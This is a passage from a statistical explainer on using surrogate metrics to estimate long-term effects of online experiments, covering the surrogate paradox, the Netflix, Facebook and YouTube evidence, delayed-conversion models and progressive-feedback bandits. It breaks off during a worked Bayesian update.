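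A treatment can change how the surrogate relates to the outcome. Athey and colleagues describe a researcher who uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If the old advertisements were informative, people clicked because they wanted the item, so clicks and purchases rose together. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who don't want the item, so a prediction based on the old data will overestimate purchases. Adding the time visitors spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, because someone who clicked on a misleading headline will probably leave quickly. Athey and colleagues make the same case for judging schools by several tests, since teachers can coach pupils for a single test without improving their long-run prospects.

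### How large the error can be

Athey and colleagues give formulas for the bias from each assumption. As before, $S$ stands for the surrogates, and $\rho(S)$ is the surrogate score, the share of participants with those surrogates who had the treatment. The share treated in the whole experiment is $\rho$. Background characteristics are again left out. If surrogacy fails but comparability holds, the true effect differs from the index estimate by

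$$\tau - \tau_{\text{index}} = E_{\text{exp}}\left[\{\mu_{\text{exp}}(S,1) - \mu_{\text{exp}}(S,0)\}\,\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right]$$

The part in curly brackets is the missed effect. It compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated participants with the same surrogate values. The fraction is a weight that depends on how well the surrogates predict who was treated. In an evenly split test, the weight is 1 for surrogate values where half the people saw the new page, and 0.36 where 90% did.

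The streaming service's new page drove away 3% of subscribers but barely changed viewing hours. About half the participants at any given number of hours therefore had the new page, so the weight is close to 1 and the bias is about −3 points.

It may seem odd that the bias shrinks when the surrogates reveal who was treated. But if comparability holds and nearly everyone in the experiment with certain surrogates had the treatment, the old outcomes for those surrogates must already include most of its direct effect. That can't be true of a page that nobody saw last year, so comparability fails too, and the analyst needs a second formula:

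$$\tau - \tau_{\text{index}} = E_{\text{exp}}\left[\{\mu_{\text{exp}}(S) - \mu_{\text{obs}}(S)\}\,\frac{\rho(S)-\rho}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right]$$

This is the bias when comparability fails and surrogacy holds. The curly brackets now contain the gap between the experiment and the old data for people with the same surrogates. The fraction is positive for surrogate values that are more common among treated people and negative for those that are less common. If the treatment doesn't change the surrogates, the fraction is zero everywhere and the gap causes no bias. If the link is a straight line, the bias is the change in the slope multiplied by the treatment effect on the surrogate. In the example with the cheaper rival, that is −1 × 0.3 = −0.3 points.

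When both assumptions fail, the two biases add up. If the page drives away 3% of subscribers regardless of their viewing, and nobody in the old data saw it, the total bias is exactly −3 points. Whatever amount the weight removes from the surrogacy bias, it adds to the comparability bias.

An analyst can estimate the weights from the experiment, but not the missed effect. At most, she can learn the average outcome of treated and untreated people combined, and even that requires comparability. Suppose the outcome is profit per customer, half the customers with certain surrogate values were treated, and the average across both groups is $100. Both groups may average $100, the treated may average $200 and the untreated nothing, or the treated may average $1,100 while the service loses an average of $900 on the untreated. If profit has no upper or lower limit, any gap between the two groups fits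 the data, so the bias can be any size and the analyst can't rule out any treatment effect. The same is true without comparability, because nothing then ties outcomes in the experiment to those in the old data.

A yes-or-no outcome limits the bias, because a group's retention rate must be between zero and 100%. If half of the subscribers with the same surrogate values had the new page and 78% of them all stay, the most extreme possibility is that every treated subscriber stays and only 56% of the untreated do, or the reverse. The missed effect can therefore be up to 44 points in either direction. That range is far too wide to be useful when the forecast gain is 1.1 points, and the limits for GAIN were too wide to show even the sign of the effect.

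The analyst can get a narrower range if she assumes a limit on the missed effect. If she assumes it is at most 1 point in either direction, the true gain from the new page lies between about 0.1 and 2.1 points. If she allows for 2 points, the new page may cause a loss. Trying different limits is useful because it shows how large the missed effect would have to be to change the decision, but the limit she settles on has to come from her knowledge of the product or from earlier experiments.

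### The surrogate paradox

The errors so far are mostly in the size of the effect, but a surrogate can also give the wrong sign. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) define the *surrogate paradox* as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They show that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the formal definitions that statisticians had previously proposed.

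Bibaut and colleagues describe how a good predictor could be a bad surrogate on a subscription service. In this invented version, 80% of subscribers are loyal and 20% are at risk of leaving. A new page gives the loyal subscribers more of what they like but makes the service slightly worse for those at risk.

| Subscribers | Hours a week, old page | Hours a week, new page | Staying, old page | Staying, new page |
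|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal (80%) | 12.0 | 13.0 | 95% | 95% |
| At risk (20%) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 60% | 56% |
| All | 10.4 | 11.1 | 88.0% | 87.2% |

Average viewing rises by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 hours, while retention falls by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. With the old page, loyal subscribers watched 8 hours more than those at risk and were 35 points more likely to stay, a slope of about 4.4 points per hour. An analyst who multiplies this slope by 0.7 hours will forecast a retention gain of about 3.1 points.

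This can happen without a direct effect, and without extra viewing harming anyone. The page added viewing among loyal subscribers, who would have stayed anyway, and removed half an hour among those at risk, which lowered their retention by 4 points. Past experiments might not reveal this, because they would estimate the average effect of an hour across everyone whose viewing they had changed. The analyst would see the problem if she knew before the test which subscribers were at risk and made a separate forecast for each group.

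The paradox can occur even if the team that designed the page wanted to please everyone. It doesn't require a system that optimizes for viewing hours, although training one to do so creates further ways to fail. Long-run experiments are needed to measure how often the sign reverses on real platforms.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) treats approving a harmful treatment as the least acceptable error a surrogate can cause. People usually worry more about approving a treatment that does nothing or, worse, does harm than about rejecting one that would have helped.

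### What would rule the paradox out

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele set out conditions that are sufficient to avoid the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives his three questions about a potential surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because they share a cause? Might the people whose surrogate changes with treatment differ from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate deserves more confidence, but that is still a subjective judgement. For the streaming service, the corresponding concerns would be annoyance with the page, free time, and the difference between loyal and at-risk subscribers.

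*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three formal conditions that together guarantee that a treatment which improves the surrogate doesn't worsen the outcome. It credits them to Parast and colleagues (2024). In the conditions below, $S(1)$ and $Y(1)$ are a person's surrogate and outcome with the treatment, $S(0)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same measurements without it, and higher values are better.

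People with better surrogates must have better outcomes, or at least no worse ones, both with the treatment and without it:

$$P(Y(w) > y \mid S(w) = s) \text{ does not fall as } s \text{ rises, for } w = 0, 1$$

Old data can support this for people who didn't have the treatment. For those who did, the analyst has to wait for their outcomes.

The treatment must also raise the surrogate, or leave it unchanged, across its whole range:

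$$P(S(1) > s) \ge P(S(0) > s) \text{ for every } s$$

A change can raise the average and still fail this condition. If everyone in the invented example watches exactly their group's average, all subscribers watch more than 3.75 hours with the old page but only 80% do with the new one. The failure would be visible in the experiment's data within two weeks, so a service that checks the distribution of viewing time as well as its average could catch this version of the paradox before anyone cancels.

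Finally, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate:

$$P(Y(1) > y \mid S(1) = s) \ge P(Y(0) > y \mid S(0) = s) \text{ for every } s$$

This condition is weaker than the surrogacy assumption in one respect, because it allows a helpful direct effect. But an analyst can't check it until the outcomes arrive, and it can fail even when there is no paradox. In the free-time example, subscribers with the new page were less likely to stay than others who watched the same number of hours, yet the page improved retention. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a service that required all three would reject some surrogates that give the right sign.

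Other statisticians have looked for conditions that reject fewer good surrogates. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Yin and colleagues (2020) found conditions that can be tested on observed data and are "almost necessary" for excluding the paradox. A treatment that helps on average can still harm some people. Ma and colleagues (2021) looked at individuals and worked out limits on the share for whom a good surrogate result could hide harm.

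Even a surrogate that passes all these tests is only certain to get the direction of an effect right. If free time inflates the estimated value of an hour threefold, a service may correctly predict that a new page will help and still spend far too much on building it.

The heart trial shows how hard the last of the three conditions is to check. The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced, so the drugs were almost certain to reduce them again. Doctors also had good evidence that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. If both conditions held, patients on the drugs must have died more often than untreated patients with equally few extra beats. The investigators could find that out only by giving some patients a placebo and counting the deaths in both groups.

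## What long-run experiments show about surrogates

Most of the experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe don't think surrogates often get the sign of an effect wrong, a mistake that would lead companies that rely on short tests to launch changes that hurt them. In their experience, an effect that is positive after a week or two is usually still positive months later, although its size may change a lot. At Pinterest, for example, an experiment with badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect, one too large to put down to chance, had become a significant effect in the other direction.

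Netflix has published the most systematic evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, went back to 200 tests of its recommendation algorithms, which compared 1,098 test groups with their controls. They asked whether Netflix would have made the same decisions after 14 days as after 63. The long-term outcome was a metric averaged over all 63 days, and they predicted it from the same metric's values on each of the first 14:

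$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \hat\beta_1 Y_{i,1} + \hat\beta_2 Y_{i,2} + \dots + \hat\beta_{14} Y_{i,14}$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the value for user $i$ on day $t$. This is an autosurrogate with a separate weight for each day. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights either from the same users' behaviour before the test or from another test in the same product area, and the two versions gave very similar results.

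If Netflix had launched every new version whose effect was positive and significant, the 14-day prediction would have led to the same decision as the 63-day result about 95% of the time. Agreement was high largely because few versions qualified for launch on either measure. Of the versions that qualified at 63 days, 65% also qualified on the prediction, and 79% of those that qualified on the prediction also qualified at 63 days. These figures imply that only about a tenth of all versions qualified at 63 days, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. In round numbers, 105 versions qualified at 63 days, of which 68 also qualified on the prediction and 37 did not. Another 18 qualified only on the prediction.

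Those 18 were not necessarily mistakes, since the 63-day results also contain chance variation and none of the 18 was significantly harmful at 63 days. Some of the agreement is automatic because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

Zhang and colleagues think two-week tests are worth using despite missing some good versions. They would let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 50% more to find the same number of good versions. This assumes that the additional ideas would be as good as the current ones and would cost little to test.

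### Tests that changed sign

Some effects reverse. The table shows four examples that Sigerson and colleagues collected, along with an advertising test in which the effect grew but kept its sign.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook showed people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group | After 1 month, activity was higher, with impressions up about 0.4% | After 2 years, activity was lower |
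| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time was higher than without the change |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their queries | People came back less often |
| Pandora varied the number of advertisements for 21 months | Effects were already measurable after 2 months | After 1 year, effects could be more than twice as large |

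In all four reversals, the lower-quality version looked better at first. People click on clickbait immediately but learn only gradually to avoid a site full of it. In the Bing test, poor results made people search again for the same thing, so a company that counted queries would have mistaken a worse service for a better one. Sigerson and colleagues do not report how long that test ran or how large its effects were.

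When an early result has the wrong sign, the consequences depend on the change being tested. A company that stopped the YouTube or notification test early would have rejected a good idea, and one that judged Facebook's ranking formula after a month would have dropped the quality terms and lost activity later.

Participants said reversals are more likely in two other areas, games and booking-site prices. A game can earn more for a while by pressing its players to spend, then lose money as they leave. Prices on booking sites are hard to test because a price change may lead people to book earlier without booking more. Airbnb has found that such shifts in timing can give the early and late effects opposite signs, and its tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

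The Netflix study could easily have missed reversals like these, since even a nine-week test might have ended too soon. YouTube's reversal happened between three weeks and three months, and the effect in Facebook's ranking test changed sign between one month and two years.

### Why nobody knows how common reversals are

Participants thought that published examples make reversals look more common than they are, because a reversal is more interesting than an effect that kept its sign. But companies' choices about which tests to continue can also hide reversals. Teams usually stop an ordinary test early if it has a very large effect, good or bad. They are especially quick to stop one that seems harmful, so there is less evidence about how initially negative effects change over time. If YouTube had abandoned its ranking change after three weeks, nobody would have known that watch time would recover.

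To measure later effects, some companies use a *long-term holdout*, in which a random group of users stays on the old version for months or years after everyone else has moved to the new one. Engineers have to maintain the old version, and the holdout group goes without an improvement, so companies tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes, which may not behave like the thousands of small ones. Companies also often keep adding to the new version during the holdout. After a year, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes, and it may be impossible to isolate the effect of the original one.

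Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company needs at least a few long experiments to validate a surrogate. A handful may be enough to show that a surrogate forecasts badly, but learning a new surrogate from experiments takes many more.

### How shared noise distorts past experiments

Workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments because observational data can be misleading. Researchers at Pandora tried to predict the results of the company's 21-month advertising test with several observational methods, some with detailed controls. Many of the estimates were biased, and some had the wrong sign. However, two companies at the workshop reported that treatment effects on their observational surrogates were highly correlated with the long-term effects.

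A streaming service that has completed many long tests could plot each test's effect on viewing in the first two weeks against its effect on retention a year later, and fit a line through the points. The slope should show how much retention rises when a change adds an hour of viewing. But both estimates come from the same people, so the chance differences in free time described earlier affect both.

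A placebo test shows the problem. An analyst randomly divides subscribers who all have the same page into two groups of 10,000 and compares the groups' viewing and retention. Every true effect is zero because nobody got a treatment. But if the analyst repeats this many times and plots the differences in viewing against the differences in retention, the points still form a line, because groups that watch more by chance also tend to have higher retention. Sigerson and colleagues describe doing the same with real experiments by shuffling the records of who got which version, and strong relationships between the metrics still appear.

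In the earlier free-time example, an extra hour of viewing raised a subscriber's chance of staying by 0.5 percentage points, but people who watched an hour more were 1.5 points more likely to stay. The placebo line would have a slope of 1.5. With real experiments, the slope is a mixture of the two numbers:

$$\text{slope} = w\,\beta + (1-w)\,c, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

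Here $\beta$ = 0.5 is the true effect of an hour of viewing, and $c$ = 1.5 is the slope among users. The variance of the true effects on viewing across tests is $\sigma_s^2$, and the variance of the chance differences is $\sigma_e^2$. In the example, viewing has a variance of 8, so with 10,000 people in each group $\sigma_e^2$ = 2 × 8/10,000 = 0.0016. A typical chance difference is therefore 0.04 hours a week, or about two and a half minutes. If the true effects are typically the same size, $w$ is one half and the slope across tests is 1.0, which is twice the true effect.

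Larger tests reduce this bias, but more tests of the same size don't. Groups of 40,000 would cut the variance of the chance differences to a quarter, raising $w$ to 0.8 and lowering the slope to 0.7. But all of a company's tests have to share the same users, so it can rarely quadruple the size of each test.

### How splitting each experiment removes the noise

The standard instrumental-variable method, two-stage least squares, has the same bias, because it amounts to fitting a line through the averages of the test groups. Bibaut and colleagues avoid it by splitting each test's users at random. With two halves, A and B, and a single surrogate, their estimate is

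$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_k \hat s_k^{A}\,\hat y_k^{B}}{\sum_k \hat s_k^{A}\,\hat s_k^{B}}$$

In test $k$, $\hat s_k^{A}$ is the estimated effect on viewing in half A, and $\hat y_k^{B}$ is the estimated effect on retention in half B. Over many tests, the chance differences average out and only the true effects remain. In the example, the numerator averages 0.0008 per test and the denominator 0.0016, which gives the correct slope of 0.5. The denominator also uses both halves, because squaring the estimate from one half would count its noise as a real effect on viewing and make the slope too small.

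This works only with many tests. With 100 tests like those in the example, the denominator would typically be off by about 32%, and with 1,000 by about 10%. Bibaut and colleagues point out that a company needs only the averages for each part of each test, which it can record routinely. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) extends this approach to nonlinear relationships.

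Sigerson and colleagues list other remedies. An analyst can estimate the shared noise from user-level data and subtract it. She can also leave out the noisiest surrogates, although this causes bias if one of them carries an important part of the effect. A third option is to use only the experiments with the strongest effects, where noise matters less, but a relationship learned from unusually large changes may not hold for ordinary ones. In a 2026 case study, Meta used past experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts long-run changes in new experiments. The method also used *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a model from relying too heavily on noisy measurements.

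All of these methods need enough suitable experiments. To learn a surrogate index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long tests as the index has components, and many companies have too few. Participants generally agreed that an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and that it may go out of date as notifications change. Targeting a surrogate directly can also break its relationship with the long-term outcome.

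### Judging a surrogate by its decisions

A company may not need to know the exact value of an extra hour of viewing if its surrogate leads to good launches. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses *cross-validation* to compare decision rules, which are standard procedures for turning test results into actions. It uses one part of each test's users to determine whether a rule would launch the change, and another part to estimate what the launch would have gained. If the same users were used for both, a rule would get credit for launching changes that only did well by chance. Adding up the gains over past tests shows which rule would have worked best, without assuming anything about how the surrogate causes the outcome.

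How much a company should rely on a surrogate also depends on the size of the test. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) considers a related problem, where the outcome that matters arrives on time but is too noisy to be much use. At Netflix, people click on a title before they play it. Plays matter more for the programme he studied, but clicks respond more clearly to changes in the product. In 15 tests with 50 test groups, about 60% of the effects on clicks were statistically significant, compared with only about 25% of the effects on plays.

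Chou combines the two effects in a weighted average. With enough users, the best weights are approximately proportional to

$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

$\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the true effects across past tests, and $\Omega$ contains those of the metrics across users. $\Gamma$ measures how closely each metric's true effects are related to those on plays, $n$ is the number of users in each group, and $z$ sets how strong the evidence must be before a launch. As $n$ grows, the noise term in the middle disappears and all the weight moves to plays. For the Netflix tests, the best rule used only clicks when each group had fewer than about 2 million users. Clicks had 52% of the weight at the median size of 5 million users per group, and about 10% at 25 million.

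A surrogate becomes less useful as the test grows, even though a larger test also measures the surrogate more precisely. A change can raise clicks without affecting plays, and a larger test is more likely to detect that rise. In Chou's simulations of changes with no effect on the main outcome, a rule based only on an imperfect surrogate led to more false launches as the number of users increased.

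Chou also split the Netflix tests to check for shared noise and found little difference between the two slopes. Each group had millions of users, so the chance differences were small compared with the real effects on clicks.

### Forecasting from similar experiments

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, forecast a test's long-term effect directly from the effects in earlier tests. They call a company's stock of completed long tests an *experiment reservoir*, and theirs held 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. For a new test, they find past tests whose effects rose and fell similarly in the early weeks. They then fit a regression to those tests to predict the effect on day 55 from the daily effects on days 6 to 19. The method needs only each test's daily averages, so it runs in seconds or minutes, whereas an analysis of user-level records can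 take hours or days.

This method doesn't need the surrogacy assumption, which rules out a change continuing to affect people after the short test ends. A permanent change to an app does continue to affect them, but if similar past changes did too, the late effects of those changes already include this influence. Hartog and colleagues had good reason to avoid the usual assumptions. In the DoorDash data, treatment effects followed a different trend over time from the control group's average outcomes, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about twice in 100,000 times. A model that had learned how ordinary outcomes develop would therefore have predicted the treatment effects poorly.

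To test the method, they trained it on 50 to 140 past experiments and forecast the next 50. It had smaller errors than two methods that forecast each group's average outcome. They could not compare it with the ordinary surrogate index because their dataset had no user-level records. Their theory also assumes that the tests are large enough that chance differences between users hardly matter. If that isn't true, the estimates of the early and late effects share noise. They scored the forecasts against the estimated effect on day 55, so some of the method's accuracy may have come from predicting that noise.

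### Is an autosurrogate good enough?

Most workshop participants found it hard to improve on a simple autosurrogate. Managers like autosurrogates because they can understand them. They lose trust in a more complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved.

An autosurrogate isn't always available or suitable. A one-week test can't measure how many people use a service at least once a month, and few people book a trip in any given fortnight, so a travel site has to look for earlier signs of interest. Early revenue can also be a poor guide to later revenue if a company gets it by annoying its users. In the GAIN trial, the effect on early employment was nearly twice the long-term effect, whereas the surrogate index gave an estimate close to the actual long-term effect. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also tested an index, and after the first month the index's estimates of the effect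 on 18-month subscriber revenue were indistinguishable from estimates that used the actual revenue.

The index did much worse in a broader test outside the technology industry. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried it on nine randomised trials in developing countries, including trials of cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The trials had followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each one, the researchers hid the treated participants' later outcomes, fitted an index to the control group, and compared its estimate with the actual effect. They predicted the outcome in five ways, from a single surrogate to machine learning, each with and without background characteristics.

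All ten versions underestimated the effects on average, seven of them significantly. The average shortfall was between 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations, where one *standard deviation* is the typical spread of outcomes in the control group. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the index captured little more than half of it at best. Comparability was unusually easy to satisfy in these trials, because the index came from people in the same trial.

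Missing surrogates are the most likely reason. Deworming, for example, may raise a child's later income partly through social skills that nobody measured. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction models, which pulled individual forecasts towards the average. This explanation is weaker because any sensible forecast from limited information does the same, and the average effect is still correct if surrogacy holds. They also found no sign that indices which predicted individual outcomes better had less bias.

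Adding background characteristics made the bias slightly worse in all five cases. Bernard and colleagues suggest that two errors had been partly cancelling out. Children from richer homes are more likely both to finish school and to go to university, so a model that ignores wealth exaggerates the value of finishing school. This offsets some of the error from missing surrogates. They advise against relying on errors happening to offset each other.

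The shortfall seemed to grow with the size of the effect. Across the nine trials, each extra point in the trial's own estimate went with an average of only 0.3 extra points in the index's estimate. Noise in the trial results may explain some of this, because it pulls that slope toward zero. Bernard and colleagues try to rule this out by plotting the index's error against the trial result, but the slope of that plot is always the first slope minus one, so it adds no new evidence. Noise doesn't bias the average shortfall in this way.

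They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but any single estimate may overstate it. The bias of their preferred version averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if the biases were roughly normally distributed, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. The index may also do worse in other trials. Researchers usually follow people for many years only if a programme has worked early and they expect its effects to last, and long-term outcomes are easier to predict in those cases.

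Netflix predicted a nine-week average from two weeks of the same metric, while Bernard and colleagues used development trials to predict outcomes years ahead, often from different measurements. They also judged surrogates differently, with Netflix testing launch decisions. In the development trials, the index's standard errors were on average 52% of those from the actual long-term outcomes. If an index halves both the estimated effect and its standard error, the ratio that determines statistical significance stays the same. Such an index would do well on Netflix's test even though every estimated effect was half the right size.

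This may not matter to a government that only wants to know whether a programme helps. But if it compares the estimated benefit with the cost, it could reject a programme worth nearly twice what it costs.

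## Learning while the outcome is still arriving

A surrogate index is usually fitted to outcomes that have all arrived, but many systems have to keep learning while some results are still pending. An online advertising company, for example, has to pick an advertisement each time a page loads, and on some contracts it earns money only if someone clicks and then buys. It sees the click at once, but the purchase may follow within milliseconds or take months, according to *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017).

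The company's log has one row per click, with a date if the person made a purchase. A blank date may mean the person will never buy, or only that they haven't bought yet. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. If the company counts every blank as a failure, its model will underestimate the purchase rate.

Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 7 days. The share of these purchases that arrive within 3 days is

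$$1 - e^{-3/7} \approx 0.35$$

Out of 1,000 three-day-old clicks, 35 have led to a purchase, 65 will do so later, and 900 never will. A model trained on these clicks therefore learns a purchase rate of about 3.5%.

Because of the delay, advertisements can also be ranked in the wrong order. A second advertisement, for something cheaper, might lead to a purchase on only 6% of clicks, but after one day on average. By day 3 its observed rate is 5.7%, so it looks better than the first one, although fewer of its clicks eventually lead to a purchase.

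If the company waits 30 days, it will have recorded nearly 99% of the purchases, but its model will be a month out of date. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes this trade-off between accurate labels and fresh data. Some systems avoid the wait by counting each click as a failure at first and adding a second copy, marked as a success, if a purchase follows. In the example, 1,000 clicks eventually become 1,000 failures and 100 successes, a rate of 9.1%. This is much closer to the true rate, but recent clicks still seem less likely to lead to purchases than they are.

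### Separating whether from when

If the company knew how long purchases take, it could divide 3.5% by 0.35 to get 10%. But it can't learn the typical delay from the delays it has seen so far. Among purchases that arrive within 3 days, the average delay is only 1.4 days, because the slow ones are still missing.

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) therefore fits two models together. One predicts whether a click will ever lead to a purchase, and the other predicts when. For click $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance of an eventual purchase and $\lambda_i$ the rate of the exponential delay, so that the average delay is $1/\lambda_i$. Both depend on the user and the advertisement. If the purchase came after a delay $d_i$, the click contributes $p_i\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i d_i}$ to the likelihood. If there has been no purchase and the click is $a_i$ days old, either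 there will never be one or it is taking longer than $a_i$ days. The full likelihood is

$$L = \prod_{\text{bought}} p_i\,\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i d_i} \times \prod_{\text{not yet}} \left(1 - p_i + p_i e^{-\lambda_i a_i}\right)$$

For a new click without a purchase, the second factor is 1 whatever the value of $p_i$, so the click does not affect the estimates. As the click ages without a purchase, it gradually becomes evidence of failure, because the factor falls towards $1-p_i$, the usual value for a failure. In the example, the factor is 0.965 after 3 days and 0.901 after 30.

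*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes how to fit such models using *expectation–maximisation*. The algorithm estimates the chance that each blank will turn into a purchase, refits both models counting those chances as partial purchases, and repeats. Suppose the company already knows the delays and starts from a purchase rate of 3.5%. The first round gives each three-day-old blank a 2.3% chance of a later purchase, which adds 22 expected purchases to the 35 observed and raises the rate to 5.7%. The next two rounds give 7.1% and 8.1%, and the estimate keeps rising to 10%.

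When the delays are also unknown, the data may not distinguish how many people will buy from how long they take. If 20% of people bought after an average of 14 days, 1,000 three-day-old clicks would produce about 39 purchases. The true figures produce 35, and the difference is smaller than the 6 or so purchases by which that count typically varies by chance. Safari and colleagues warn that the estimated delays can be badly biased when most records are censored, especially early in data collection, and propose a correction. They also offer a quicker alternative to Chapelle's method. Their alternative first fits a model that treats every click without a recorded purchase as a failure, then adjusts it for the share of purchases that should have arrived.

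The model might fail if the assumptions listed in the paper don't hold. It assumes that the purchase rate stays fixed over time and that almost all purchases happen within a set window, which is 30 days in the data the paper uses. It also assumes that purchases are final, so it can't account for a buyer who returns a television.

The exponential distribution is another weak point, because it implies that someone who will eventually buy but hasn't yet is as likely to buy on the tenth day as on the first. Yoshikawa and Imai note that real delays are often periodic and differ from case to case. They estimate the shape of the delay distribution from data for each kind of user and advertisement, and their model predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real dataset. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling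 delayed feedback*, add that delays differ between advertisers and can change over time, and that one click may lead to several purchases.

### Choosing before the results are in

An advertising company's choice of advertisements also affects what it can learn, because it sees results only for the ones it shows. Computer scientists call this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options, called *arms*, and sees the reward for that arm alone. It has to balance trying uncertain arms against using the one that looks best. *Regret* is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

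A common method is *Thompson sampling*. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, draws a random number from each, and chooses the arm with the highest draw. This suits late rewards because the learner keeps trying different arms while it waits, whereas a rule that always picks the arm with the highest score would repeat the same choice until new results changed the scores. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) combines Thompson sampling with a model of whether and when a purchase will happen, so that missing purchases don't count as failures during the experiment.

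Claire Vernade and co-authors pointed out in 2020 that a learner relying only on final results can't keep up if the world changes about as fast as those results arrive. Better statistics can't help, because the results are already out of date when they come in. For example, a news site might want headlines that bring in subscribers. If readers take two months to subscribe and a topic stays popular for one, each result describes a topic that has already faded.

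Vernade and co-authors' remedy is to use an intermediate observation that arrives quickly and has a stable relationship with the final result. Suppose that 8% of readers who finish an article later subscribe, against 2% of those who don't. If half of this week's readers finish the article under a given headline, the site can expect 5% to subscribe. If only a fifth finish next week, it can lower its forecast to 3.2% without waiting two months. The share of readers who finish can change quickly, but the 8% and 2% must stay the same over time, and they must hold for every headline. The second requirement is a form of the surrogacy assumption, and a clickbait headline that leads people to finish the article and then resent it would break it.

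### A belief about a whole trace

Often, the final result arrives in pieces. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, study how Spotify recommends new podcasts. Their long-term reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 60 days after first trying it:

$$R = Y^{(1)} + Y^{(2)} + \dots + Y^{(60)}$$

Here $Y^{(j)}$ is 1 if the user listened on day $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the list of 60 values is the user's *trace*. The full reward takes two months to arrive, but after ten days Spotify has observed the first sixth of the trace and can use it to forecast the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this *progressive feedback*.

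The method assumes that each show has an average trace $\theta$, which varies from show to show, and that individual users vary around it:

$$\theta \sim N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y_u \sim N(\theta, V)$$

The average of all shows is $\mu$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how shows differ from one another, including how well a strong first week predicts later listening. The matrix $V$ describes how users of a single show differ from one another. Spotify estimates all three from older shows whose 60 days are over. A daily listening record is either 0 or 1, so a normal distribution describes it poorly, but the approximation matters less when the method averages many users.

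The distribution for a new show starts from these estimates. When a user's first $\ell$ days $y_{1:\ell}$ are in, a *Bayesian filter* updates the whole average trace, including days nobody has reached:

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\left(\Sigma_{1:\ell} + V_{1:\ell}\right)^{-1}\left(y_{1:\ell} - \mu_{1:\ell}\right)$$

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma - \Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\left(\Sigma_{1:\ell} + V_{1:\ell}\right)^{-1}\Sigma_{1:\ell,\cdot}$$

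The subscript $1:\ell$ denotes the observed days, and the dot denotes all 60 days. The first line adjusts the forecast according to how far the observed days differ from their predicted values. The second line reduces the uncertainty.

### One update by hand

To simplify the calculation, suppose the trace has two parts, the days of listening in the first week and the days of listening in the rest of the 60 days. The numbers here are invented. Among older shows, the first part averages 1.5 days with a variance of 0.25, and the second averages 2.0 days with a variance of 1.0. Their covariance is 0.4. The forecast for a new show is therefore 3.5 days, with a variance of 0.25 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.05, or a standard deviation of 1.43 days.

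Ten users now finish their first week, having listened on 2.1 days on average. First-week listening has a variance of 2.5 among users of the same show, so the average of ten has a noise variance of 0.25. The observed average is 0.6 days above the forecast, and the filter adjusts each part as follows:

$$\text{first week: } 1.5 + \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.25} \times 0.6 = 1.80$$

$$\text{later weeks: } 2.0 + \frac{0.4}{0.25+0.25} \times 0.6 = 2.48$$

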